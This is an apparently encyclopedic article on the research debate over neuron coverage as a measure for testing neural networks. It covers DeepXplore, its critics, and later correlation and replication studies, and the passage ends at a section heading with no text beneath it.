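# Suman Jana and the debate over neuron coverage in testing neural networks

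## What DeepXplore claimed for neuron coverage in 2017

Neuron coverage measures how thoroughly a set of test inputs exercises a neural network, by the share of the network's neurons that at least one input activates. Suman Jana, a computer scientist at Columbia University, introduced it in 2017 with his Columbia colleagues Kexin Pei and Junfeng Yang and with Yinzhi Cao of Lehigh University. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) made the measure part of a tool of the same name, which generates test inputs and flags likely errors without anyone having to label the inputs. The paper won a best paper award at that year's Symposium on Operating Systems Principles, and Jana still lists it as the start of a line of work that treats neural networks as programs to test and verify.

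Researchers have argued about neuron coverage since 2018, and much depends on which of three claims they have in mind. Coverage might measure the variety of a test suite, the set of inputs used to test a system. It might predict how many errors the suite exposes. Or it might be a good target for a test generator to raise. A measure can track variety without predicting errors, and a measure that predicts errors in ordinary test suites can stop doing so once a generator optimises for it. The 2017 paper offers some evidence on variety and on targets, but very little on prediction.

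### Why code coverage fails for networks

A neural network consists of layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a fixed activation function and passes the result on. One common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), turns any negative sum into zero, and a neuron that outputs zero has no influence on the neurons after it. Engineers choose the layout of the layers, but training sets the weights, so nobody writes the rules by which the network sorts its inputs.

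Testers of ordinary software have long used code coverage, the share of a program's code that a test suite executes, because a bug in a line that no test runs will stay hidden. Pei and colleagues illustrate this with a program that fails only when its input is one particular hexadecimal number, which random testing would almost never hit. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) note in *DeepGauge* that a space-engineering standard requires tests to execute every statement of the software at two of its critical levels.

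Code coverage doesn't work well for a neural network because the code is a set of generic arithmetic routines that run in full whatever the input. Pei and colleagues fed ten randomly chosen inputs to each of their networks and executed 100% of the code every time. Neuron coverage for the same inputs, with the activation threshold at 0.75, never went above 34%. For ResNet50, a photo classifier with 94,059 neurons, it was 0.3%. This is a good argument against code coverage, but a weaker argument for neuron coverage than Pei and colleagues claimed, since any measure that is low for a few inputs would also have looked better than code coverage in this comparison.

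In 2017, researchers could already produce errors on demand with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gets them wrong. Pei and colleagues objected that the alterations have to stay tiny, because after a visible change a person must check whether the right answer is still the same. They also objected that adversarial examples activate roughly as few neurons as random inputs do, which they took to mean that the examples miss many kinds of error. This second objection matters only if neuron coverage measures something relevant to finding errors.

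### The definition and its assumption

Let N be the set of neurons in a network, T the test suite, out(n, x) the output of neuron n for input x, and t the activation threshold, the value above which a neuron counts as activated. Then

NCov(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|

The formula in the 2017 paper has "for all x" in place of "for at least one x". Read literally, it would count only the neurons that every input activates, so adding tests could lower the score but never raise it. This must be a slip, because the surrounding text and the description of the experiments make sense only with "at least one".

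The paper's worked example is a toy network of eight neurons that sorts pictures into cars and faces. With the threshold t set to 0, a picture of a red car activates five neurons, so coverage is 5/8 = 0.625. A second picture of a red car that activates the same five would not change the coverage, but a picture of a face that activates two of the other three would raise it to 7/8. Coverage does not depend on how often inputs activate a neuron or how far its output exceeds the threshold.

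The choice of t matters a great deal. Pei and colleagues used 0 for their main results, 0.25 when they measured what coverage adds to the search, and 0.75 when they compared neuron coverage with code coverage. If a network's layers produced outputs on different scales, they rescaled each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1 before applying the threshold.

Pei and colleagues link neuron coverage to a network's behaviour by assuming that each neuron tends to extract its own feature of the input, independently of the others. On this assumption, activating a new neuron amounts to exercising a new rule. They cite earlier work on visualising networks in support, but concede in a footnote that one cannot always match a neuron to a particular object or property.

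DeepXplore's own motivating example shows a further gap in neuron coverage. Suppose a network has one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red, and it mistakes a clown's red nose for a car. Ordinary test photos rarely contain a red nose, so the error stays hidden. Because neuron coverage counts each neuron separately, a test suite can cover both neurons with a photo of an ordinary face and a photo of a red car, even if it contains no photo of a clown.

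### How the tool searches for tests

DeepXplore needs several networks built for the same task. It starts from a seed, an unlabelled input that all of them put in the same class, c. It picks one network at random, here called j, and one neuron n that no test has activated yet. Then it looks for changes to the input x that raise this quantity:

Σ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

Fₖ(x)[c] is network k's confidence that x belongs to class c. The sum runs over every network except j, so it is large when the others remain confident in c. Subtracting network j's confidence, with weight λ₁, makes the quantity grow as that confidence falls. Together these terms push the networks towards disagreement. The last term, fₙ(x), is the output of the inactive neuron, and raising it can push the neuron above the threshold. λ₂ sets the weight of coverage relative to disagreement, and at λ₂ = 0 coverage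 has no effect on the search.

DeepXplore searches by gradient ascent on the input. Unlike ordinary training, which adjusts the weights, it holds the weights fixed, calculates how the quantity above would change with each pixel, and moves the pixels a small step in the direction that raises it. After each step it compares the networks' predictions. If j now differs from the rest, the tool saves the altered input, updates its record of activated neurons and moves to the next seed. If not, it takes another step. The run ends when coverage reaches a level the user chose beforehand. Even if an input activates the target neuron, the tool adds it to the suite only if the networks disagree.

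Without constraints, gradient ascent would soon turn a photograph into noise, so the tool corrected each step to keep the input plausible. Pei and colleagues allowed three kinds of change to images: brightening or darkening the whole picture, covering part of it with one small rectangle, and adding many tiny black rectangles to imitate dirt on a lens. For Android apps, the tool could add entries to the manifest, the file that declares an app's components and permissions, but could not delete entries or change the code. For PDF files, it followed restrictions from earlier work on malware.

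DeepXplore compared the networks' answers using differential testing, which runs several systems built for the same task on one input and treats disagreement as a sign of error. Jana and others had already used the technique on conventional software, such as the programs that check security certificates. It needs at least two systems and misses any mistake that all of them share, though Pei and colleagues thought such mistakes unlikely for networks that different people had built and trained.

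Differential testing and neuron coverage are separate parts of DeepXplore, and either can be used without the other. Differential testing flags a possible error when networks disagree about the same input, while neuron coverage only steers the search towards neurons that earlier tests left inactive. The paper became famous for finding thousands of "incorrect corner case behaviors", including a simulated car that steers into a guardrail when the image gets slightly darker. These results are all disagreements between networks, so they are mainly evidence for differential testing, and support coverage only to the extent that it helped find them.

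### The evidence for coverage

The experiments used 15 networks, three for each of five datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs (ImageNet), frames from a driving video, PDF files and Android apps. DeepXplore started each run with 2,000 seed inputs and found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each network.

The most direct support for coverage as a measure of variety comes from a small experiment on LeNet-5, a digit classifier with 268 neurons. Pei and colleagues drew 100 pairs of images of the same digit and 100 pairs of different digits, and counted the activated neurons shared by each pair. Each image activated about 84 neurons on average. Pairs of the same digit shared an average of 74.2, compared with 45.9 for pairs of different digits. So a suite with many different digits should activate more neurons than a suite of only eights. This is evidence that coverage reflects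 coarse variety between classes, but the experiment did not examine differences within a class, such as odd handwriting or a dark photo, and errors often depend on those.

Pei and colleagues also compared the neuron coverage of DeepXplore's inputs with that of the same number of random inputs and adversarial examples. On average, DeepXplore's inputs activated 34.4% more neurons than the random inputs and 33.2% more than the adversarial examples. This was expected, since DeepXplore was the only one of the three methods that tried to raise coverage. The result shows that DeepXplore's optimiser works, but not whether higher neuron coverage is worth having.

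The retraining experiment comes closer to showing a practical benefit. Pei and colleagues added 100 generated inputs to the 60,000 training images of three digit classifiers, labeled them by the networks' majority vote, and trained for five more rounds. Average accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than it did with the same number of random or adversarial inputs. They did not compare these results with retraining on inputs that DeepXplore had generated with the coverage term switched off, so it is unclear whether the gain came from coverage or from the disagreements between the networks.

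DeepXplore's results also showed that neuron coverage can reach its maximum quickly. Starting from nine seeds, DeepXplore reached 100% coverage of the MNIST networks in under eight seconds. For ImageNet it needed 35 seeds and less than a minute. These figures exclude the fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, because some neurons there were very hard to activate. Once a test suite reaches 100% coverage, the score cannot distinguish it from a suite a thousand times larger. A higher threshold makes full coverage harder to reach. At t = 0.75, all 10,000 MNIST test images together covered only 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons, depending on the network. But then whether a suite looks complete depends on the tester's choice of t, and the paper gives no principle for choosing it.

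### What the coverage term added

Pei and colleagues isolated the effect of coverage by running DeepXplore on 2,000 MNIST seeds with the coverage term off (λ₂ = 0) and on (λ₂ = 1), three times each, with t = 0.25.

| Run | Neuron coverage, off → on | "Diversity", off → on | Disagreements found, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 237.9 → 283.3 | 871 → 776 |
| 2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 194.6 → 253.2 | 789 → 680 |
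| 3 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 170.8 → 182.7 | 734 → 658 |

Each time, coverage rose by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and the number of disagreements fell by 10% to 14%. Another experiment in the paper is consistent with this. When Pei and colleagues raised λ₂ in steps from 0.5 to 3, DeepXplore took longer to find its first disagreement on all five datasets.

DeepXplore justified accepting fewer disagreements by pointing out that they are easy to multiply. Anyone can make tiny changes to an image that already divides the networks, and all the resulting disagreements will have the same cause. A raw count is therefore a poor measure of a test suite's quality, and a smaller but more diverse set of disagreements may be more useful. The paper had also warned earlier that high coverage alone might not expose many errors. The argument is sound, but it leaves diversity as the only thing the coverage term can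 be said to have improved, so the case for that term depends entirely on the diversity score.

Pei and colleagues calculated the diversity score by summing the absolute pixel differences between each generated image and its seed, then averaging these sums. The score measures how far the images have moved from their seeds, so it cannot show whether they differ from one another or whether their errors have different root causes. A hundred identical images would score very well if they were all far from the seed.

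The experimental set-up adds to the problem. Apart from a gallery of examples, Pei and colleagues allowed only changes of brightness in their image experiments, which add the same amount to every pixel. If we ignore pixels that reach the end of their range, the distance from the seed is the size of the brightness shift multiplied by 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image. The rise from 237.9 to 283.3 in the first run would correspond to an increase in the shift from 0.30 to 0.36 per pixel. That may be only a side effect of giving the search a second goal, which could lengthen its path before the networks disagree. The score also varied a good deal without the coverage term, from 170.8 to 237.9 across the three runs, which is a wider gap than adding the term produced in any single run.

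DeepXplore's only test of coverage as a target for generating inputs produced fewer disagreements and a gain on a score that may well reflect brightness. This small test on one easy dataset hardly settles the question, but its result is consistent with a later finding by Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure*, that raising coverage led to fewer detected defects. Pei and colleagues never tested whether coverage predicts errors, which would have required measuring the coverage of many test suites and checking whether those with higher coverage exposed more errors.

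### How the idea spread

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) still used neuron coverage in *DeepTest*, but dropped differential testing. They searched for combinations of image changes, such as rotation and blur, that activate more neurons in driving networks, and flagged an error when the steering on an altered image differed too much from the human driver's. They treated coverage as a stand-in for varied behaviour because it correlated with steering angle. But the correlations for their three networks were −0.10, −0.11 and 0.78, and a correlation with steering angle does not show that higher coverage exposes more errors.

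Ma and colleagues accepted the general approach and criticised the measure. A single threshold for all neurons makes little sense, they argued, when some neurons have outputs that are always small and others have outputs that are always large. Rescaling each layer separately for every input also means that a value of 0.3 stands for different things on different images. And when they compared ordinary test images with adversarial versions, neuron coverage came out almost the same for both, at every threshold they tried. Their alternative records the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data, and most of their finer criteria use that range:

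- *k-multisection coverage* divides each neuron's range into k equal sections and gives the share of all sections that the tests reach.
- *Boundary coverage* is the share of the regions outside those ranges, one below and one above for each neuron, that the tests reach.
- *Strong activation coverage* is the share of neurons that at least one test drives above the top of their range.
- *Top-k coverage* is the share of neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer for at least one test.

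All four coverage scores generally rose when Ma and colleagues added adversarial examples to the standard test images. On LeNet-4, another digit classifier, one type of adversarial example raised strong activation coverage from 13.5% to 27.7%. They took this as a sign that higher coverage makes finding defects more likely. However, the additions doubled the MNIST suite to 20,000 images, and extra inputs can never lower any of these scores. For a fair comparison, they would also have needed to measure coverage after adding 10,000 new natural images instead, which they did not do.

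In November 2019, *Communications of the ACM* published a shortened version of *DeepXplore*. Pei and colleagues withdrew nothing in it, keeping the figures of 34.4%, 33.2% and "up to 3%" and the statement that neuron coverage is a good measure of how comprehensive a test is. They added a section on limitations, where they concede that the tool tries only a few kinds of change to an input and cannot guarantee that a network is free of errors. That section does not criticize neuron coverage and mentions it only as the guide for DeepTest's search. The article's references do not include *DeepGauge*. The shortened version still describes disagreement and coverage as both crucial to thorough testing, but it omits the experiment that ran the tool with and without the coverage term.

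## The two main critiques, 2019 and 2020

In May 2019, four researchers at Nanjing University argued that testers were crediting coverage with errors that an adversarial search had found. Their four-page paper, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019), deals with all structural coverage criteria, which score a test suite by the internal parts or states of a network it exercises. Neuron coverage is the simplest of these. In November 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues, most of them at UCLA, published a study in which they built a test generator to raise neuron coverage and measured the effect on the tests. Li and colleagues mainly dispute that coverage predicts errors, while Harel-Canada and colleagues dispute that it is a good target for generating tests.

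### Adversarial examples in every cell

In a second paper that year, *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019), the Nanjing group set out the two assumptions on which code coverage relies. The first is that if one input that runs a given part of a program triggers an error, every input that runs that part will, so a tester needs only one input for each part. The second is that a test suite with high coverage is diverse, and so includes the unusual cases where rare errors occur.

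Adversarial examples break the assumption that inputs which activate similar neurons are alike. An adversarial example can look the same as an image that the network classifies correctly and activate almost the same neurons, so a coverage criterion may treat the two as equivalent. A test suite with only the correctly classified image then gets full credit but misses the error. The assumption that coverage reflects the diversity of inputs is also doubtful. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) point out in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* that more diverse inputs do not necessarily raise a network's coverage.

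Li and colleagues then considered the space of internal states that the criteria divide into cells. This space can be enormous. Even if each of the 268 neurons of LeNet-5 could only be on or off, there would be 2²⁶⁸ combinations, more than 10⁸⁰, while MNIST has only 70,000 images. Li and colleagues found that natural inputs, the kind a network receives in use, are very sparse in such a space, while adversarial examples turn up almost everywhere. A search for errors will therefore succeed in nearly any cell, whether or not coverage guided it there. They concluded that the errors reported for high-coverage tests were "more likely due to the adversary-oriented search".

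DeepXplore fits this description well, since it found more disagreements with its coverage term switched off. But the argument about sparseness applies less well to neuron coverage than to finer criteria. Neuron coverage counts neurons one at a time, so LeNet-5 has only 268 cells to fill, rather than 10⁸⁰. Its problem is that the cells are too coarse. According to *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022), Li and colleagues had both problems in mind. The criteria may be too coarse to isolate adversarial examples and too fine for natural errors, which are so rare that most cells contain none.

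If the adversarial search is responsible for the errors, coverage should stop predicting them once the tests contain only natural inputs. Li and colleagues tried this and found no correlation between a test suite's coverage and the number of inputs the network got wrong. DeepXplore lacked this kind of test, but the evidence is limited. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, describe the work as a preliminary study on only two datasets. A correlation with any measure would also be hard to detect, because a classifier that is right 98% of the time makes about two errors in 100 natural images, so suites of that size hardly differ in their number of errors. Chen and colleagues gave the same reason for the weak correlations on natural inputs in their own, larger study.

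In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022), Cody, Lanus and colleagues claimed to have disproved the result. They trained a network on upright MNIST digits and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. For each image they recorded four features: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how dense the ink is, and where the image falls on a map that a separate network had learned. They then calculated what share of the pairs of feature values found in the upright images was missing from the rotated ones. As the angle grew, this share rose from 0 to 28% and accuracy fell from 99% to 17%.

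This doesn't support neuron coverage, because Cody and colleagues' measure doesn't use any information from inside the network under test. The correlation also disappeared when they left out the fourth feature. In addition, a digit lying on its side is hardly a natural input for a network trained on upright digits. Their experiment shows that errors increase as test data become less like the training data, which Li and colleagues had not denied.

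Li and colleagues proposed estimating a network's accuracy in a particular use, such as reading scans at one hospital, instead of searching for individual errors. They label only a small sample, chosen so that the network's last hidden layer activations on the sample resemble those on all the unlabelled data. This method needs about half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision.

### A generator that aims for coverage

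Harel-Canada and colleagues started from two standard methods for making adversarial examples. Both search for a small change to an image that makes the network misclassify it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) limits how much any pixel may change and, within that limit, searches for the change that most increases the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answer is. The Carlini-Wagner attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, has no fixed limit and searches for the smallest change that causes an error.

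To these attacks they added a term meant to raise coverage. With it, the Carlini-Wagner attack minimises

α · L(h(x + δ), y) + ‖δ‖ + λ · Σ div(outₗ(x + δ), U)

L is a version of the loss that falls as the network's prediction moves towards a wrong class, and α is its weight. ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any pixel. The last term compares outₗ, the activations in layer l, with U, a uniform distribution in which all the layer's neurons are equally active. div is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become less alike. The sum runs over the layers that the attack targets. A larger λ gives more weight to evening out the activations, which should lift inactive neurons over the threshold.

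Coverage rose in most cases. At t = 0.2 the original images covered 22.8% of the neurons on average, and the altered ones covered about a sixth more. But evening out a layer also lowers the activation of its most active neurons, which may be why average coverage fell for one of the driving networks, by 6% at t = 0.5 and by 16% at t = 0.75. The term also rewards every image for activating the whole layer, whereas DeepXplore targets a neuron that no earlier test has activated. A suite can reach high coverage with images that each activate different neurons, but this generator isn't designed to produce such suites. The study therefore tests one way of raising coverage, which may not be the best.

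Harel-Canada and colleagues used eight networks: four for MNIST, two for CIFAR10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and two that predict steering angles. They generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each, varying the attack, its settings, λ and the targeted layers, and measured coverage at thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75.

They judged the suites by three yardsticks. Attack success is the share of altered images that the network gets wrong. For naturalness they used two scores from research on image generators, and left out MNIST because the scores suit photographs. The Inception Score is high when a separate classifier clearly recognises each image and finds many classes in the set. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the altered images with the originals, and lower is better. The last yardstick is how evenly the network's predictions are spread over the classes, which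 they measured with a formula from ecology:

evenness = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log C

Here pₖ is the share of predictions that fall in class k, and C is the number of classes. The score is 1 if the network predicts every class equally often and 0 if it predicts the same class every time.

### What the correlations support

Each measure has 64 possible correlations with neuron coverage. In the table, a correlation is strong if it is above 0.7 or below −0.7.

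| Yardstick | Strong, higher coverage better | Strong, higher coverage worse | All cases with higher coverage worse | No value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 2 | 1 | 33 | 8 |
| Naturalness | 1 | 10 | 44 | 0 |
| Evenness of predicted classes | 3 | 1 | 21 | 4 |

In their abstract, Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that higher coverage leads to fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and more biased predictions. Their data support the conclusion about naturalness much better than the other two. Ten of the eleven strong correlations for naturalness link higher coverage to less natural inputs, and they come from three of the four networks. But the statement that raising coverage "invariably increases FID" is too strong, since 8 of the 32 correlations with FID are in the opposite direction.

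The results on attack success show an unreliable relationship more than a harmful one. The 33 negative cases include correlations as small as −0.04, which cannot be significant with roughly 130 suites for each network and attack. Averaged over the networks, the correlations run from −0.38 to 0.10. The hypothesis also required a correlation that was both positive and strong, so five correlations between 0.52 and 0.59 for ResNet56, one of the photo classifiers, count as failures. The coefficients are Pearson correlations, according to Harel-Canada's master's thesis, *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2019), an earlier version of the study with six networks. A Pearson correlation measures only how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Each PGD correlation also pools suites made with three different limits on pixel changes, and a looser limit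 makes it easier for the attack to succeed, regardless of coverage.

Varying λ gave a more direct result. Average attack success was 65% at λ = 0 and 53% at λ = 1, and it fell at every further step until it reached 35% at λ = 100,000. DeepXplore's experiment with and without its coverage term had given a similar result. But an optimiser often does worse at its first goal when given a second, whatever the second is. To show that coverage itself was responsible, Harel-Canada and colleagues would have needed to test another term with the same weight but unrelated to coverage, and they report no such test. This matters less to someone who only wants a working test generator, since the generator finds fewer wrong answers with the coverage term whatever the reason.

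Attack success is also a questionable stand-in for defects. Both attacks are designed to maximise it, so almost any addition to them will look bad by this measure. Raw counts have a further weakness, which Pei and colleagues had pointed out: many failures can share one cause. Aghababaeyan and colleagues therefore group similar wrong predictions and treat each group as one fault. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found that coverage-driven methods produce fewer failures than ordinary attacks but uncover different defects, a benefit that a success rate would not capture.

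The claim about biased predictions has the weakest support. Harel-Canada and colleagues calculated 60 correlations between coverage and the evenness of predictions, and 39 are positive. Averaged over the networks, the correlations are positive for both attacks at all four thresholds, ranging from 0.01 to 0.35. If anything, higher coverage went with slightly more even predictions, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract.

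Their evidence for bias comes mainly from a separate experiment on MNIST. They first measured coverage for 100 images of each digit at ten thresholds, and found that eights usually activate the most neurons and sixes the fewest. They then took 300 correctly classified images, 30 of each digit, and altered them to raise coverage. Coverage rose by about 40%, and 45% of the predictions became "8". So a generator can raise coverage by pushing every image towards the class that activates the most neurons. *NCCR* (2025) also reports that images of the same digit activate similar neurons in three other MNIST networks, and warns against raising coverage blindly because different classes should have different coverage.

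The mechanism is plausible, but this is one suite on one network. For that network and threshold, the correlations between coverage and evenness were −0.02 with one attack and 0.11 with the other. Harel-Canada and colleagues don't report how many images the network would have classified as eights under the plain attack. The evenness of 0.26 they give for the altered suite is also too low, because with 45% of predictions in one of ten classes, their formula gives at least about 0.30, even if all the other predictions fell in a single class.

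Harel-Canada and colleagues expected critics to blame their generator, so they also ran the published code of DeepXplore and DeepTest. None of DeepXplore's correlations was strongly favourable on any measure, and only one of DeepTest's was, for evenness at t = 0.5. The researchers also found that many of the two tools' images were driving scenes that had turned completely white but kept their original labels. Nobody could choose a steering angle from a blank picture, so a wrong answer on one is no evidence of a fault. This casts doubt on the error counts the tools reported. The white images are weaker evidence against coverage, because brightening a picture far enough turns it white with or without a coverage term.

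### Whether a neuron is the right unit

DeepXplore justified counting neurons by assuming that each one extracts its own feature independently of the others. Harel-Canada and colleagues reply that neurons in a layer work together and that many respond to a mixture of unrelated things. Their example, from Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's *Feature Visualization* (2017), is a neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars. A photo of a cat would activate this neuron, and the test suite would then get credit for testing cars too. Interpretability researchers, who study what the internal parts of networks do, call such neurons polysemantic.

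Coverage could still carry some information, since images of different digits activated different neurons in DeepXplore's experiment. But a tester can no longer assume that activating a new neuron means exercising a new rule.

Their other objection holds even if every neuron represents a single feature. If n neurons are each either on or off, there are 2ⁿ possible patterns, but a generator that maximises coverage can aim for the one with all of them on. Suppose one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. A single image with a vehicle and a stop sign covers both neurons, so the suite looks complete even if it has no images of roads with only a vehicle, only a stop sign, or neither. In DeepXplore's clown example the reverse happened, and only the combination went untested.

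Ordinary code coverage has a similar limitation, since a test suite can execute every line of a program without trying every path through it. The objection is therefore strongest against using full coverage as a goal, and it does not rule out treating low coverage as a warning.

Harel-Canada and colleagues are more cautious in the body of the paper than in the abstract. They "do not claim that NC [neuron coverage] is useless", but warn that naively trying to raise it can sacrifice other things testers want. They recommend pursuing defects, naturalness and evenness together when generating tests. They also compare their result with *Coverage is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), in which Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes reported a similar result for code coverage in ordinary software. That 2014 paper also inspired *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage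 and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019).

The comparison with code coverage does not count entirely against neuron coverage, because engineers still use code coverage widely. But the original reason for code coverage is that tests can't reveal bugs in lines they don't execute, which is true regardless of any correlation. The case for activating every neuron is weaker, because some neurons may stay inactive for every realistic input, and a generator may have to produce unrealistic images to activate them.

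## Correlation studies and replications, 2019 to 2023

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested one way of raising neuron coverage. From 2019, other groups studied more broadly whether coverage is related to the quality of a test suite, or of a network retrained on that suite. Their findings differ partly because they measured quality differently. Some used a network's robustness, meaning how well it keeps giving correct outputs when its inputs are perturbed. Others counted the wrong outputs that a suite exposes, or the distinct faults behind them.

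### Coverage and robustness

Dong, Zhang and colleagues carried out the largest of the early studies, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 networks to classify MNIST digits or CIFAR10 photographs, attacked each one with three methods, and retrained it separately on the adversarial examples from each attack. This gave them 100 networks in total and took more than 6,100 hours of GPU time. They measured robustness with the CLEVER score, which estimates the smallest change to an input that could alter the network's answer, and the global Lipschitz constant, which limits how far the output can move for a given change in the input. Higher CLEVER scores and lower Lipschitz constants indicate greater robustness.

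Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score, between −0.16 and −0.29, and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. Of the other criteria, only strong activation coverage had a positive correlation with robustness, and it was weak and limited to CIFAR10.

Dong and colleagues ran the same test images through every network, so they compared networks, not test suites. Their result means that a network isn't more robust just because the standard test images activate more of its neurons. It doesn't show whether a suite with higher coverage is better for testing a given network. Inozemtseva and Holmes had compared many suites for the same program in their study of ordinary software.

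Dong and colleagues also measured how much each network's coverage rose when they added adversarial examples to the test images, and how much its robustness changed after they retrained it on examples from the same attack. The two were unrelated for every criterion except top-k coverage, where the correlation on CIFAR10 was negative. But they kept only the adversarial examples that had fooled the network, and the attacks' average success rates ranged from 25% to 94%, so the sets of examples differed in size as well as in coverage.

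Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, tested retraining more directly. They took eight networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR10 or SVHN (house numbers from street photographs) and enlarged each network's training set in ten steps. At each step they added the 250 generated images that raised coverage most, then retrained the network. Coverage rose, but none of their eleven measures of robustness improved steadily, and no correlation between a coverage criterion and a robustness measure, positive or negative, was stronger than about 0.4.

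Both groups also compared the criteria with one another. Dong and colleagues found that neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage and top-k coverage tend to rise and fall together, while boundary coverage and strong activation coverage correlate mainly with each other. Most of the finer criteria therefore provide overlapping information. In Yan, Tao and colleagues' data, neuron coverage at an activation threshold of 0.1 had a correlation of −0.26 with neuron coverage at 0.9, so two testers who chose those thresholds could easily disagree about which test suite was more thorough.

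### DeepHunter against a gradient attack

Coverage might still help a tool find errors even if it doesn't predict robustness. Yan, Tao and colleagues tested this by comparing the PGD attack with DeepHunter, which makes many altered copies of an image and uses a coverage score to guide further alterations. DeepHunter can change an image's brightness, contrast, blur and noise, and can shift, scale, shear or rotate it.

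They generated 1,000 images with each method for each network. On seven of the eight networks, at least 99.8% of the PGD images caused an error, compared with 61.7% to 94.4% of DeepHunter's. On the eighth, a photo classifier called VGG-16, DeepHunter's images caused errors more often than PGD's (94.4% compared with 88.7%). PGD also made much smaller changes to individual pixels. The researchers concede that pixel changes are not an ideal measure, because rotating a picture alters many pixels greatly without changing what it shows.

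This is good evidence about which tool finds more errors but weaker evidence about coverage, because PGD calculates which change will do most harm, whereas DeepHunter tries alterations and checks the result. To isolate the effect of coverage, Yan, Tao and colleagues would have had to run DeepHunter with its coverage feedback switched off. In a more telling experiment, they modified gradient attacks to limit the change in coverage, and the attacks still succeeded almost every time. A tester who keeps only the inputs that raise coverage would discard many errors of this kind.

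They then retrained copies of the networks on images from coverage-guided testing or from PGD. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the three SVHN networks.

| Retrained on | Ordinary images | Coverage-guided images | PGD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage-guided images | +1.7 to +4.3 | +5.1 to +6.9 | 0 to +1.1 |
| PGD images | −3.9 to −6.1 | −4.8 to −5.2 | +44.6 to +50.6 |

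Each kind of retraining protected only against its own kind of image. On MNIST, however, PGD training also raised accuracy on coverage-guided images by 0.2 to 3.4 points. On VGG-16, coverage-guided retraining failed, and accuracy on ordinary images fell to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Yan, Tao and colleagues attributed the failure to DeepHunter's large alterations, which made it hard for the training to converge.

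In 2022, Yang and colleagues repeated and extended this work in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*. They added a larger network, higher-resolution images and more ways of generating tests, and retrained the networks in a way closer to ordinary development practice. They confirmed that coverage-driven methods are worse than gradient attacks at finding errors and at making networks more robust, and that training against gradient attacks doesn't repair the defects that coverage-driven methods find.

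Yan, Tao and colleagues had attributed this last result to the different ways in which the methods alter images. A gradient attack can make only changes whose effect on the output it can calculate by differentiation, while DeepHunter has no such limit. To test this explanation, Yang and colleagues restricted the coverage-driven methods to changes that a gradient attack can make. Training against gradient attacks still failed to repair the defects, so the difference in alterations can't be the whole explanation. This gives testers a reason to use both kinds of tool, but it doesn't show that the coverage score causes DeepHunter to find different defects.

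*Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) came closer to separating coverage from the rest of the method. The researchers tested a network that finds people in crowded scenes. They altered images with everyday transformations, corruptions such as noise, and an adversarial attack, and counted an altered image as a bug if the network did much worse on it. They also tried a stricter definition that also required the image to raise coverage. Retraining on the bugs made the network more robust, but the researchers found no evidence that the coverage requirement helped.

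### How suite size creates a correlation

Many comparisons of coverage with errors use test suites of different sizes. Larger suites tend to have both higher coverage and more errors, so the two will rise together even if they are otherwise unrelated.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose each neuron in a network has a 1% chance of responding to any image, and the network gets 10% of images wrong, whichever neurons they activate. On average, a suite of n random images will then cover a fraction 1 − 0.99ⁿ of the neurons and produce 0.1n wrong outputs.

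| Images in the suite | Expected neuron coverage | Expected wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.5% | 5 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 10 |
| 200 | 86.6% | 20 |

Across these suites, higher coverage always goes with more errors, even though the example makes the two independent. Among suites of exactly 100 images, the correlation would be zero.

Adding natural images can raise coverage as much as adding adversarial examples. Chen and colleagues measured k-multisection coverage of 58.5% on the photo classifier ResNet-20 with 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised it to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 more natural images instead raised it to 64.5%. Ma and colleagues had not made this comparison. Yan, Tao and colleagues found an extreme case in a criterion that counts the different patterns formed by the most active neurons in each layer. The count mostly reflected the number of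 images, rising almost in a straight line as images were added and about as fast for natural images as for adversarial ones.

Chen and colleagues compared only suites of the same size. For each of nine combinations of network and dataset, they built sets of 500 suites that mixed natural and adversarial inputs in random proportions. With 1,000 inputs per suite, the correlations between neuron coverage and the share of adversarial inputs ranged from −0.86 to 0.34. They concluded in 2020 that structural coverage does not, in general, measure how effective a test suite is.

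### The evidence in coverage's favour

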